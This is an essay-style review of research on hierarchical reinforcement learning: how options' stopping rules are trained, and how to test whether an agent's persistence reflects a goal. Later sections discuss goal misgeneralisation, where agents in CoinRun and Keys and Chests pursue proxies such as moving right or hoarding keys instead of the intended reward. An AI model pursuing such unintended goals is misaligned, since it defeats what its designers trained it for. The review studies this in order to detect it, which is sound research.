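In Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment, players repeatedly chose a potion to brew and tried to work out its recipe. Claude chose the same potion as on the previous trial 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right on only 7% of trials. People repeated their choice 54% of the time and got the recipe right on 40% of trials. A general tendency to repeat itself would explain Claude's results in both games, even if it had no attachment to filling a net with crab.

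The persistence scores can't separate these possibilities, because they combine every reason for staying into one number. Molinaro and colleagues did not report whether temptation and frustration affected the models differently as a net filled up. A model that ignored plentiful octopus but gave up on crab when the crab ran out would resemble people in a way that repetition alone couldn't explain.

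## Finding out what the stopping rule was trained for

The people in the fishing game decided for themselves when to empty a net. A call-and-return agent can come closer to that freedom if it learns its termination function instead of getting it from the designer, since experience then shapes when its options end. But the learning algorithm adjusts the termination function to increase a quantity the designer picked, so any persistence left after training is not necessarily the agent's own.

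### How an agent learns when to stop

In the option-critic method, Bacon and colleagues train the termination function by gradient ascent, which nudges each parameter in whichever direction raises the expected reward. As in the proof that interrupting never lowers value, the value of arriving in state $s'$ with option $o$ running is

$$U(o,s') = \big(1-\beta(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s')\,V(s') = Q(s',o) - \beta(s')\,A(s',o),$$

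where $A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$ is the advantage, or how much more the agent can expect from carrying on than from choosing again. With $Q$ and $V$ held fixed, a small increase in $\beta(s')$ changes $U$ by $-A$ times that increase. In the cell where the grid agent slipped, the east option had an advantage of $0.21 - 0.25 = -0.04$, so raising its termination probability from 0 to 0.1 would add 0.004.

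$Q$ and $V$ aren't really fixed, because the same parameters also affect when later options end. Bacon and colleagues handle this by applying the equation again at the next step, and the one after, and adding up the results:

$$\frac{\partial U(o_0,s_1)}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s',o} d(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o).$$

$\vartheta$ stands for the termination function's parameters, and $d(s',o)$ is how often the agent arrives in $s'$ with $o$ running, with later arrivals discounted. The option becomes less likely to end in a state where the advantage is positive and more likely to end where it is negative.

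Positive advantages hardly ever occur. If the top-level policy always picks the option with the highest value, then

$$A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - \max_{o'} Q(s',o') \le 0.$$

The advantage is 0 when the running option is the best one and negative otherwise, so the training signal can raise the termination probability but not lower it. Ending an option carries no penalty, since the agent can pick the same one again immediately.

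Random exploration changes this slightly. If the grid agent picks one of its two doorways at random a tenth of the time, $V$ in the slipped cell falls from 0.25 to 0.248. The south option then has an advantage of 0.002 and the east option −0.038, so the push towards ending the worse option is still 19 times as strong as the push towards keeping the better one. Errors in the estimated values add to the pressure to end options. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that another option often looks better during learning just because the estimates are noisy.

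Options therefore tend to shrink until they last a single step. Bacon and colleagues saw this and countered it by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained agents on Atari games without any such correction, and the termination probability quickly rose to 100%. Training on task reward alone may thus remove the persistence that was supposed to belong to the agent.

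One early result seems to favour the goal reading. In the four-rooms environment, Bacon and colleagues' options were more likely to end near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. They noted that this fits the intuition that doorways make good subgoals. But the termination probabilities all started at 0.5, and training raises them fastest where the agent often arrives with an option much worse than the best one available. The pattern could therefore reflect probabilities that were rising towards 1 everywhere and had so far risen most near doorways.

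### Whether learned stopping helps at all

In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) examined the rule that this training approaches, which ends an option unless continuing is worth strictly more than choosing again. They proved that the rule ends every option after one step if the agent uses the same values to choose options and to decide when to end them, and always picks the highest-valued option. The agent then behaves exactly like one programmed to end every option after one step.

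The rule can do harm if the agent accounts for exploration when choosing options but not when deciding whether to stop. Liu and Jing's example has two options with two actions each. The good option gives a reward of 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, while the bad one always gives ½. The agent tries every action once, ending with the bad option. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give 0. The part of the program that chooses options adds a bonus for those rarely tried, so it would choose the good one. But the termination test leaves out the bonus and compares ½ with 0, so the agent stays with the bad option and never collects the data that would correct its mistake.

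Over $T$ steps, the expected loss compared with always choosing the good option is at least $(T-2)/64$. An agent that ends its option at every step loses at most about $64\ln T + 2$, which is far less when $T$ is large. Liu and Jing also proved a more general guarantee for agents that always stop. Such an agent is equivalent to a non-hierarchical one that chooses among option-action pairs, so the known limits on the loss of a well-designed learner of that kind can apply to it too.

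This is consistent with the theorem that interruption never lowers value, because the theorem assumes correct values and a fixed top-level policy. The learned rule is sometimes better, since not exploring saves some wasted steps when the agent starts with the best option. The example matters here because the agent learned from task reward alone to persist with a worse option, and it persists because of two unlucky tries, not attachment to that option.

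Liu and Jing then trained agents in the four rooms, with 350 runs in each setting, and compared learned termination with a version that ended every option after one step. With two options, agents with learned termination took 12% to 24% fewer steps late in training. With four options there was little difference, and with eight they took 11% to 37% more steps. Agents built from neural networks showed no consistent pattern. In a variant with a penalty of 1 per move, Liu and Jing froze the trained agents and calculated their expected number of steps exactly. With eight options, the expected number was 117.4 with learned termination and 122.5 with forced stopping after each step, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kinds of agent needed about eight times as many steps when they had only one option.

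So the extra options helped even when none of them lasted beyond a single step. Liu and Jing traced the benefit to a fault in how the options' policies learned. In about three fifths of cells, a typical option's policy had locked onto a wrong action because it was the first that looked good, a condition they call policy necrosis. Adding options didn't correct these errors, but it reduced the share of cells where every option failed from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Letting the policies explore during training fixed the fault directly. In the original reward setting, this cut the expected journey with a single option from 306.7 steps to 55.4.

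The agent makes the same unhelpful move every time it reaches a locked cell because its policy stopped learning too early. Someone looking for goals could easily mistake this repetition for stubbornness.

### Charging the agent for switching

Designers who want options to last usually add a deliberation cost, $\eta$, which penalizes the agent whenever an option ends. Harb and colleagues showed that this adds a margin to the termination gradient, replacing $A$ with $A + \eta$.

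Suppose $Q(s,o) = 4.8$ and $V(s) = 5.0$, both measured in task reward, so the advantage is −0.2. With no deliberation cost, training makes the option more likely to end in this state. With a cost of 0.5, the sum is $-0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3$, so training makes the option more likely to continue. The effect changes direction at a cost of 0.2. At 0.5, the agent learns to continue even though it estimates that switching is worth 0.2 more in task reward. This persistence is suboptimal for task reward but is the right choice under the full training objective.

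The designer no longer decides when the option ends, but does set the margin $\eta$ by which an alternative must be better to justify ending it. The designer's choice is now part of the objective instead of the execution rule. The agent still has to learn in which states an alternative is better by more than $\eta$.

Harb and colleagues tried several costs on four Atari games. These are the final scores for the version that counts only the immediate cost of a switch:

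| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate switching penalty helped in all four games, and the highest penalty did worse than the middle one in each. A version that also counted the penalties for future switches gave more erratic results. In Hero, for example, it scored 0 with a penalty of 0.005 and 19,745 with a penalty of 0.03.

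Of the four, Amidar is the most interesting for someone looking for goals. The player moves along a grid of paths, avoiding enemies and trying to cover as much ground as possible. With no cost, the agent chose a new option at every step. With a cost, it kept one option along a stretch of path and ended it at certain intersections. This may be because intersections are where the options start to lead in different directions. Halfway along a path, the agent gains little by switching, so even a small cost prevents it. This explanation is simpler than saying that the agent wanted to reach the intersection.

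The same method can make part of a language model persist. Many such models contain groups of small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token (a word or part of a word). If the experts don't all fit in memory, loading them takes time. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) trained a controller to keep 16 of the 32 experts in each layer available and to change the selection only when necessary. On maths questions, the uncontrolled model would have needed to change its selection at 58.6% of tokens. The controller changed it at 4.1% of tokens with a deliberation cost of 0.02, and at 1.2% with a deliberation cost of 0.04.

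Accuracy on those questions fell from 71.5% without the controller to 64.0% at the lower cost and 55.0% at the higher. Shen and Henderson trained each version only once and tested it on 200 questions, so the accuracy figures are uncertain by six or seven percentage points, but the change in switching is unmistakable. Doubling the cost made the controller keep its experts more than three times as long, which is no reason to think it had become more attached to them.

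### Learning the cost as well

If the trouble is that the designer sets $\eta$, perhaps the agent could learn that too. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, show why this can't work if the agent learns the cost by maximising its return. Let $J^0$ be the expected task reward and $C$ the cost of ending an option. The agent's total return is

$$J^C = J^0 - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\beta_{t+1}\,C(s_{t+1},o_t)\right] \le J^0.$$

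For any given behavior, the penalty can only lower the total, so an agent that trains only for reward would reduce it to 0. Options would then become as short as before, because the penalty makes the agent persist.

Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the cost separately, towards a target of their own:

$$y(s,o) = \max\left\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o'\ne o} Q(s,o')\right\}.$$

If the running option is worth 5.0 and the best alternative 4.8, the target is 0.2 and the agent has a reason to continue. If the values are reversed, the target is 0 and the option tends to end. With accurate values, this agent persists only when that is best for the task, so it never shows the behaviour that made people suspect a goal.

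A learned cost can adapt to changes in the environment. In a game where a ball must reach a target among obstacles, Ammoura and colleagues moved the target after 250 training episodes. Over the next ten episodes, their agent reached it 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost and 15% for one whose cost depended on how long the option had lasted. Results varied widely across each method's ten runs. The learned cost may also lag behind a change in the environment, and the resulting errors can bring back suboptimal persistence.

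### Commitment when the agent's predictions are poor

A deliberation cost on its own favours long options, but an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of the world has a reason to keep them short, because small prediction errors build up while an option runs. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (ICML 2026) combines the deliberation cost and these errors in a "commitment loss" and derives the best termination probabilities. It covers errors from learning a model with limited data, and errors that arise because the agent observes some changing outside influence only between options.

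A rough calculation, much simpler than that analysis, shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that each switch costs $\eta$, and that at each step the agent loses $e$ times the number of steps since it last chose. An option that lasts $d$ steps then costs about

$$\frac{\eta}{d} + \frac{e\,d}{2}$$

per step, which is lowest when $d = \sqrt{2\eta/e}$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $e = 0.01$, the best length is 10 steps. It doubles to 20 if switching costs four times as much, and falls to 5 if errors grow four times as fast.

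An agent that learned this balance would have good reasons to persist, but they would be unrelated to the state the option leads to.

### Training options to end in a predictable place

The agents so far stop according to how much reward they expect. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained termination without using task reward. Their termination critic adjusts the termination function so that an observer who knows which option is running can predict where it will end. It does this by minimising the entropy of the final state,

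$$H(X_f \mid o) = -\sum_{x} p(x \mid o)\,\log p(x \mid o),$$

where $p(x \mid o)$ is the probability that option $o$ ends in state $x$. The entropy is 0 if the option always ends at the same doorway, and about 0.69 if it ends at either of two doorways with equal probability.

The termination critic's options look much more purposeful than the option-critic's. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both methods in a four-room environment with an exit that moved among eight places. The termination critic's options mostly ended in small, well-defined areas and rarely elsewhere. The option-critic's termination probabilities tended towards 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, even with a deliberation cost. The termination critic's agents also learned the task better.

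Like the hand-built doorway options, such an option would carry on in the slipped cell however much better the south doorway was. But the objective doesn't reward ending in any particular state, so always ending in the same empty corner is as good as always ending at a doorway. Harutyunyan and colleagues found in a small test that their algorithm tends to settle on the state the option visits most. A related paper, *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020), aims for diversity instead of predictability. Changing the objective again could therefore change where options stop, even if the task stayed the same.

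The termination critic fits the view that the agent has goals better than a deliberation cost does, because the agent learns the stopping place from its own experience. But the termination function only determines where the option stops. The option's policy chooses the actions that lead there, and Harutyunyan and colleagues trained that policy on ordinary reward. To show that the agent is trying to reach the stopping place, a researcher would need evidence that the policy brings the agent back there from unfamiliar positions.

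### Switches learned by predicting behaviour

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, obtained the closest match between learned switches and subgoals. They trained a network to predict the next action in recordings of grid-world agents or simulated four-legged robots visiting coloured locations in a set order. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels. Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and added a controller that steers it by altering its internal activity.

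The controller holds a code, $z_t$, that determines how it steers. At each step it generates a candidate for a new code, $\tilde z_t$, and a gate, $\beta_t$, determines how much of the candidate to use:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

The gate determines whether the old code stays in place (0) or the candidate replaces it (1). Training rewards accurate prediction of the next action and penalizes the information in the candidate codes, with weight $\alpha$. The objective has no term for switching. But a candidate that isn't used can be pure noise, which incurs no penalty, so training favors putting information into a new code only when the old one no longer predicts well.

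The gate learned to stay near 0 and jump to nearly 1 when the recorded agent moved on to its next subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match "essentially perfect" and show plots of the gate against the true subgoals for the robot. During this training, the controller could see the whole recording, including what came next, an advantage that an acting agent lacks.

The match also depended on how the prediction network was trained. It appeared over a range of values of $\alpha$ when the network stayed frozen. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the network and the controller together, most values of $\alpha$ led to a single switch at the beginning. The controller then kept one code for the entire run, which made it as persistent as possible, but its switching had nothing to do with the subgoals.

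They then kept the gate's parameters fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a policy that supplies the codes, with a reward only for completing a whole sequence of subgoals. This agent learned tasks that the comparison methods, including a version that had to change its code at every step, failed to learn within a million episodes. Keeping a code for several steps was clearly useful, but the gate had learned when to change codes by predicting other agents' behaviour. Its timing is therefore good evidence that those agents pursued subgoals, and weaker evidence that the new agent did.

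### Running the check

These cases all suggest testing whether persistence changes when we change what trained the termination function. Unlike swapping the execution rule, this test requires retraining.

1. List everything that affects the termination function during training. This includes task reward, switching costs, information terms and separate targets, but also starting values and any minimum duration.
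2. Freeze the options' own policies, so that the options themselves don't change.
3. Retrain the termination function several times with one item changed, setting it to zero if possible and then to a range of sizes. Repeat for each item.
4. Measure each retrained agent's persistence rate under call-and-return, and record the gap in task reward between the running option and the best alternative.

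With a fixed deliberation cost of $\eta = 0.5$, a well-trained agent should tend to continue when the gap is 0.2 and stop when it is 0.6. Multiplying every task reward by ten while leaving $\eta$ alone would raise the gap of 0.2 to 2.0, so the agent should then stop in that case too. Harb and colleagues likewise say that the effect of the cost depends on its size relative to the state values. An agent attached to one doorway would instead keep heading there even when the gap was far above $\eta$, while giving up its other options at about the predicted point.

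Ammoura and colleagues' experiments in the four rooms come close to this check, although they retrained everything, not just the termination function. All the agents had the same task reward:

| Switching cost | Steps to the exit | Endings per journey | Changes of option per journey | Average option length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 33.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
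| Fixed, 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Based on duration | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Options lasted 1.5 steps on average with no penalty and 27.3 steps with a penalty based on duration. The agent that persisted most took by far the longest to reach the exit, and the penalty explains its persistence without assuming it had a goal.

The table also shows that option length can be a misleading measure of persistence. With no switching cost, the agent immediately chose the same option again after more than half of all endings, so it was more persistent than its option length of 1.5 suggests. Dividing the length of the journey by the number of stretches spent on one option gives about 3.2 steps per stretch, both for this agent and for the one with the opportunity cost. By that rough measure they were equally persistent, although one agent's options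 were twice as long as the other's. Researchers should count how often the agent switches to a different option, as well as how often its options end.

Unfinished training is another source of error. If the agent has rarely visited a state, its termination probability there may still be close to its initial value, which would then explain any persistence. It also matters which termination function the researcher changes. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that acts with one termination function while learning values for another. It uses two because long options speed up learning, but options that end more often allow a better final policy. Changing only the function used for learning values could leave the agent's behaviour during training mostly unchanged.

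| What trained the stopping rule | What to change | What should happen to persistence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Improve the value estimates | It shrinks | Little is left to explain, and errors may account for it |
| Fixed deliberation cost | The size of the cost | It stops where the gap exceeds the cost | The strategy reading is enough |
| Opportunity cost | The value of the alternatives | It ends soon after another option becomes better | The strategy reading is enough |
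| Deliberation cost and model error | The accuracy of the model | It lasts longer with a better model | The strategy reading is enough |
| Predictable endings | Which states the agent visits most | It ends in a different place | Experience picks the place, but steering needs separate evidence |
| Prediction of recorded behaviour | The subgoals in the recordings | Switches move to the new boundaries | Good evidence about the recorded agents' subgoals |

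Persistence that survived all these changes, and appeared for one subgoal but not for others, would be much harder to explain away.

### Whether the cost of thinking belongs to the agent

A defender of the goal reading could reply that thinking uses time and computing power, so a deliberation cost reflects limits the agent already has. Harb and colleagues justify the cost this way, by appealing to bounded rationality, the idea that a sensible agent has to allow for such limits. Klissarov and colleagues similarly compare choosing an option to slow, deliberate reasoning and following one to fast habit.

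The reply is strongest where switching uses a measurable resource, as when a language model has to load new experts into memory. It is weaker for the Atari agents. One network produced their actions, termination probabilities and option values from shared features, so comparing the options would have taken little extra computation. Harb and colleagues chose the range of switching penalties to suit the size of the games' rewards, not by measuring computing time. The trained agents would have persisted just as much on a computer ten times as fast.

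An agent that keeps going to save the effort of switching, as people may do when they walk on to the further restaurant, has the same reason to stick with whatever option is running. So even when switching does take extra effort, the agent's persistence can't support the defender's conclusion that it values the place where this option ends. The agent may well have goals that the saved effort serves.

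## Testing whether the subgoal carries over to new settings

Changing the execution rule, or whatever trained the stopping rule, leaves the agent in the environment where it learned. There, a policy that aims at the east doorway takes the same path as one that has only stored a useful sequence of moves. Their behaviour differs once the researcher moves the doorway, blocks the way to it or makes it useless. An agent shows transfer if something it learned in one setting affects what it does in another. The term covers several abilities, some of which are much better evidence of a goal than others.

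### Three things called transfer

The least demanding kind of carryover is reusing a routine. *Matching options to tasks using Option-Indexed Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a program that keeps a library of options. Given a new goal, it retrieves the relevant ones and builds a high-level policy from them. The strategy reading predicts this, since a routine that earned reward in one task is worth trying in the next. Reuse can also be brittle. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which might fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

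An agent may instead reach the same end by new means, like the cook who drove across town for lasagne sheets. A fixed list of moves can't do this, so something in the agent must specify the end separately from the moves. This is therefore evidence against one version of the strategy reading, in which the agent walks to the doorway by following a stored routine and a rule that forbids stopping. It is still compatible with another version, in which the agent finds new routes to the doorway only because the doorway leads to the exit.

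Uncalled-for pursuit is also evidence against that version. In such cases, the agent heads for the doorway even though no option, manager or instruction sends it there and the doorway no longer helps with the task. If the doorway was only a means to task reward, the agent should stop going there once it has learned that the doorway is useless. Before then, it may keep going only because its estimate of the doorway's value is out of date.

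### Changing one thing at a time

1. Freeze the agent's weights, choose test cells where it has persisted with the subgoal, and record how often it gets there with nothing changed.
2. Move the subgoal and test again from the same cells.
3. Put the subgoal back and block the usual route, leaving another open.
4. Clear the block and move the task reward so that the subgoal no longer helps. Let the agent learn about the new reward elsewhere in the environment, but not in the test cells.
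5. Restore the old reward and weights. Replace the high-level controller that selects options, and keep the options.
6. Train a flat network, which picks every movement directly and has no options, to imitate the original agent.
7. Combine the blocked route with the moved reward.

Cells in the four-room grid are written as (column, row), counting east and south from the start cell at (0,0). The east doorway is at (3,0) and the south doorway is at (0,4). The slip leaves the agent at (0,1) with the east option running. The stored routine for that option is to go north to row 0 and then east. We assume that the agent can see walls and doorways and does not slip again.

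| Change | In the grid | A fixed rule predicts | A cached routine predicts | A pursued end predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | The east doorway moves to (3,2) | The option keeps running, wherever its policy leads | Up, then right as far as the wall at (3,0) | The new doorway in four moves |
| Usual route | A block fills (1,0) | The option keeps running, even if the agent is stuck | Up, then right into the block | Round the block in four moves |
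| Task reward | The exit is now six moves away by the south doorway | East if that option is already running, south at the next free choice | East, until practice changes the stored choice | East, despite the detour |
| Controller | A coin toss picks the east or south option before every move | East doorway first in 43% of runs | The same 43% | Clearly more than 43% |
| Architecture | A flat network imitates the agent | Persistence only if the training examples contain it | Familiar moves, which fail at a new block | Persistence in layouts missing from the examples |

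The 43% comes from a standard result about random walks. Suppose that each option's routine leads back along the same L-shaped path, which is seven moves long and joins the doorways through (0,0). Each toss then moves the agent one cell towards one end or the other. The chance of reaching the east end first is the agent's distance from the south end divided by the length of the path, or 3/7. A higher figure would mean that something outside the controller pulled the agent east, such as a south option that veers that way. But the test removes any pull that came from the old controller, so a result of 43% would not show that the agent had no preference before the replacement. It could show that the preference was in the old controller. Kobayashi and colleagues made a similar replacement when they kept their learned gate and trained a new policy to supply the codes.

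After the reward is moved, going to the doorway first takes fourteen moves (four there, four back and six to the exit) instead of six, which cuts the value of the journey from $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ to $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$. An agent repeating a cached routine and an agent pursuing the doorway as an end would both take this detour, so the final test moves the reward and also blocks (1,0). An agent following stored moves then pushes against the block, and one that treats the doorway as a means goes south. An agent that pursues the doorway as an end goes right, right, up and right to reach it, even though it no longer helps the agent get the reward.

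That result would be strong evidence for the goal reading, provided the agent is free to reselect at every step and knows where the new exit is. The first condition is needed because call-and-return combined with an option that can plan would produce the same moves. The researcher can check the second by starting the agent at (0,3), next to the south doorway, and seeing whether it goes straight to the exit.

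An agent can persist with a stored routine in a new setting even when the routine fails there. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a corridor with seven positions, where an agent must fetch a key near one end before opening a door at the other. The agent observes its position and whether it holds the key. In training it always starts at position 2, so it must already have the key by the time it reaches position 3 on its way to the door. It can therefore learn to rely on its position and ignore whether it has the key. If it then starts at position 6, it keeps trying to go through the door without the key, which might look like commitment to the goal of getting through the door.

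### Experiments on carrying options to new tasks

Many options fail when the layout changes because they are defined in terms of one task's states. The instruction "in cell (0,1), go up" is useless in a building with different cells. In *Building Portable Options*, Konidaris and Barto proposed learning options in "agent-space" instead, using features that are present in every task, with the same meaning. An agent-space version of the east option might be "if the doorway is further up than you, go up; if it is further down, go down; if it is level with you, go right". The agent can reuse this option in any later task that has the same features, even if its states are otherwise different.

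This kind of portability makes the layout test less informative, because the agent-space option would find the doorway at (3,2) even though it is still only a routine. It would fail at the block, because from (0,0) it keeps moving right into the block. Blocking the route is therefore a better test of whether the agent has a goal.

Value estimates can also carry over to new tasks. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) describes an agent that learned a shaping function over a sequence of related tasks. The function provides extra reward that leads the agent towards promising states, and it significantly improved performance in a later task. In the grid, the agent might learn that being near a doorway is promising. It would then head for doorways in buildings it had never seen, but it would be carrying over a learned means to task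 reward, which is already consistent with the strategy reading.

*Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Nayyar and Srivastava, 2024) comes closer to new-means transfer. Its program, CHiRP, faces a stream of tasks in which the starting point, the goal, the rewards and the effects of actions may change. In a taxi task it invented four options: driving to the passenger, picking them up, driving to the destination and dropping them off. It stores a symbolic description of where each option ends. For a new task, it searches for a chain of options that leads to the goal, then adjusts each option's policy to the new conditions using a reward for reaching that option's endpoint. If an option doesn't reach its endpoint, the program plans again from wherever the agent is.

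Nayyar and Srivastava gave CHiRP 20 tasks in each of five environments, including a maze, a version of the four rooms and a simplified Minecraft, and repeated the sequence ten times. A task counted as solved if the agent reached its goal in at least 90 of 100 runs. CHiRP needed less experience to learn than any of the three comparison methods. Two of them, option-critic and a standard non-hierarchical method called PPO, failed to solve tasks within the time allowed.

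CHiRP keeps the endpoint "passenger in the taxi" while the moves that achieve it change, which a cached routine couldn't do. But the endpoint lasts because the program stores it and rewards the option for reaching it. If a new task began with the passenger already on board, the search would not need to include a pick-up. If the taxi drove to the usual pick-up point anyway, it would be pursuing the subgoal when the task didn't call for it.

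### CoinRun and the work that followed

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case of an agent pursuing the wrong thing in a new setting. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere random, the agent usually ignored it and carried on to the end, still dodging enemies and obstacles well. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward it trained on.

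These agents were plain networks that chose each movement afresh, so call-and-return can't explain why they kept going right. What they were pursuing is less clear. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that its goal was to move right. But the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, which suggests that its goal was to reach that spot.

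Their Keys and Chests experiment is closer to the question of subgoals. An agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. (A language-model agent also picked up a useless key, in 17% of trajectories, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).)

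The agent seems to treat keys as an end rather than a means, but a policy suited to the old ratio would behave in the same way, and the agent could not learn that keys had become plentiful because its weights were fixed at test time. The agent also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. It already had those keys, so this looks more like attraction to key-shaped images than a goal of owning keys.

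Later work showed how much the result depends on variety in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *CoinRun* (2023) showed why such tests need a baseline. Its standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Tests that count visits to a subgoal need the same comparison, ideally with an agent that can't see the subgoal.

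*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why ordinary training allows this. Suppose every level's return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and some proxy goal call for different behaviour in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, it can end with this policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

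They also proved that a different objective avoids the problem. The objective is to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, on whichever levels the agent handles worst. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on this objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of those levels. In their experiments, methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always prevent misgeneralisation.

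In the usual four-room task, $\alpha$ can easily be 0, because the exit never moves and the doorway is always on a good route to it. Task reward then gives the agent no reason to learn "reach the exit" instead of "reach the doorway, then carry on". Defenders of the goal reading can say this explains how an agent acquires an end that its designer never chose, while defenders of the strategy reading will say the agent learned a means that training had no occasion to correct. To decide between these readings, researchers have to see what the agent does after it learns something new.

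Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent to find an object of one colour and shape in small mazes. They then retrained most of the agents on a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pairing. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross, still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although it had received no reward for them in the second stage. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

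Their preferences were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the pairings not used to calculate them. This is better evidence for the goal reading than the original CoinRun result, because the preference outlasted a long period of learning something else. But the old object didn't normally appear in the second stage, so the agents never learned that going to it was a waste of time. The experiment also involved whole goals, not subgoals within a longer task.

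### Controls for appearance, imitation and skill

Brown and Young's agents may have preferred colours and shapes rather than objects, in which case transfer would reflect how things look. To predict an agent's choices, Brown and Young fitted a matrix $M$ that measures how similar the network treats two features as being. If training starts from no preference, the value of object $x$ after training on object $g$, as a share of $g$'s own value, is

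$$\frac{x^{\top} M g}{g^{\top} M g}.$$

For an agent trained on a red cross, their fitted numbers give a blue cross $7.87/12.57 \approx 0.63$ of the red cross's value and a red ring $3.10/12.57 \approx 0.25$, so shape counted for more than colour in these agents. Colour counted for more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent that had learned to find a yellow line went to a yellow gem 89% of the time when it had to choose between the gem and a red line.

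The control separates the doorway from its appearance. Researchers could paint a dead end yellow to match the east doorway, repaint the real doorway another color, and let the agent learn elsewhere that it can pass through doorways of that color. If the agent then goes to the dead end, it was following the color. This would show that it doesn't have the goal of reaching the doorway, though it could still have another goal, such as "reach yellow things."

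A different worry about the flat network is that it may persist only because it copied a persistent teacher. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) shows how thorough such copying can be. The researchers trained student networks to play robot air hockey from 20,000 episodes by a frozen teacher, using only the teacher's actions as the correct answers. They then let the students play while the teacher supplied the action it would have taken at each step. A call-and-return teacher would pass on its persistence in this way, even in positions only the student had reached.

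Whether a copy can persist also depends on its memory. Suppose the teacher passes through (0,1) equally often with the east option and the south option running. A student that sees only its current cell learns to go up or down equally often. A student that also remembers its earlier moves can work out which option the teacher would have been running and continue to the same doorway.

Researchers should train a second copy on examples from the same teacher run under per-step reselection. If only the copy of the call-and-return teacher persists, it learned its persistence from the examples. Researchers should then test both copies with the blocked route and the moved exit, making sure that neither set of examples includes similar cases. If a copy still reached the useless doorway by another route, it would have learned more than a habit of finishing what it started.

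Imitation can also lose persistence. In *Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies* (2018), an agent inferred options from the behaviour of a hierarchical expert. The inferred options bore little resemblance to the expert's, even when the agent imitated the expert fairly well. They also ended too soon, so the researchers multiplied their termination probabilities by a factor below 1. A copy that gives up early may therefore do so because of the copying method, and adjusting it in this way builds persistence in again.

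Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because an agent may want to reach the doorway but not know how. Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path through a small maze was better explained by an attempt to reach some cell or by an arbitrary policy. When they moved the goal and the agent went reliably to its old location, the probability that it was trying to reach some cell was above 0.99. When they moved the start and the agent got stuck, that probability was only 0.07. Getting stuck doesn't show that the agent is pursuing something else, or that it had no goal before the change.

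To control for skill, researchers can put the same kind of obstacle on the way to a place the agent still goes. If the agent gets round a block on the way to the exit but gives up at a similar one on the way to the doorway, lack of skill is a poor explanation for its giving up. If it fails at both, the test gives no evidence about its goals.

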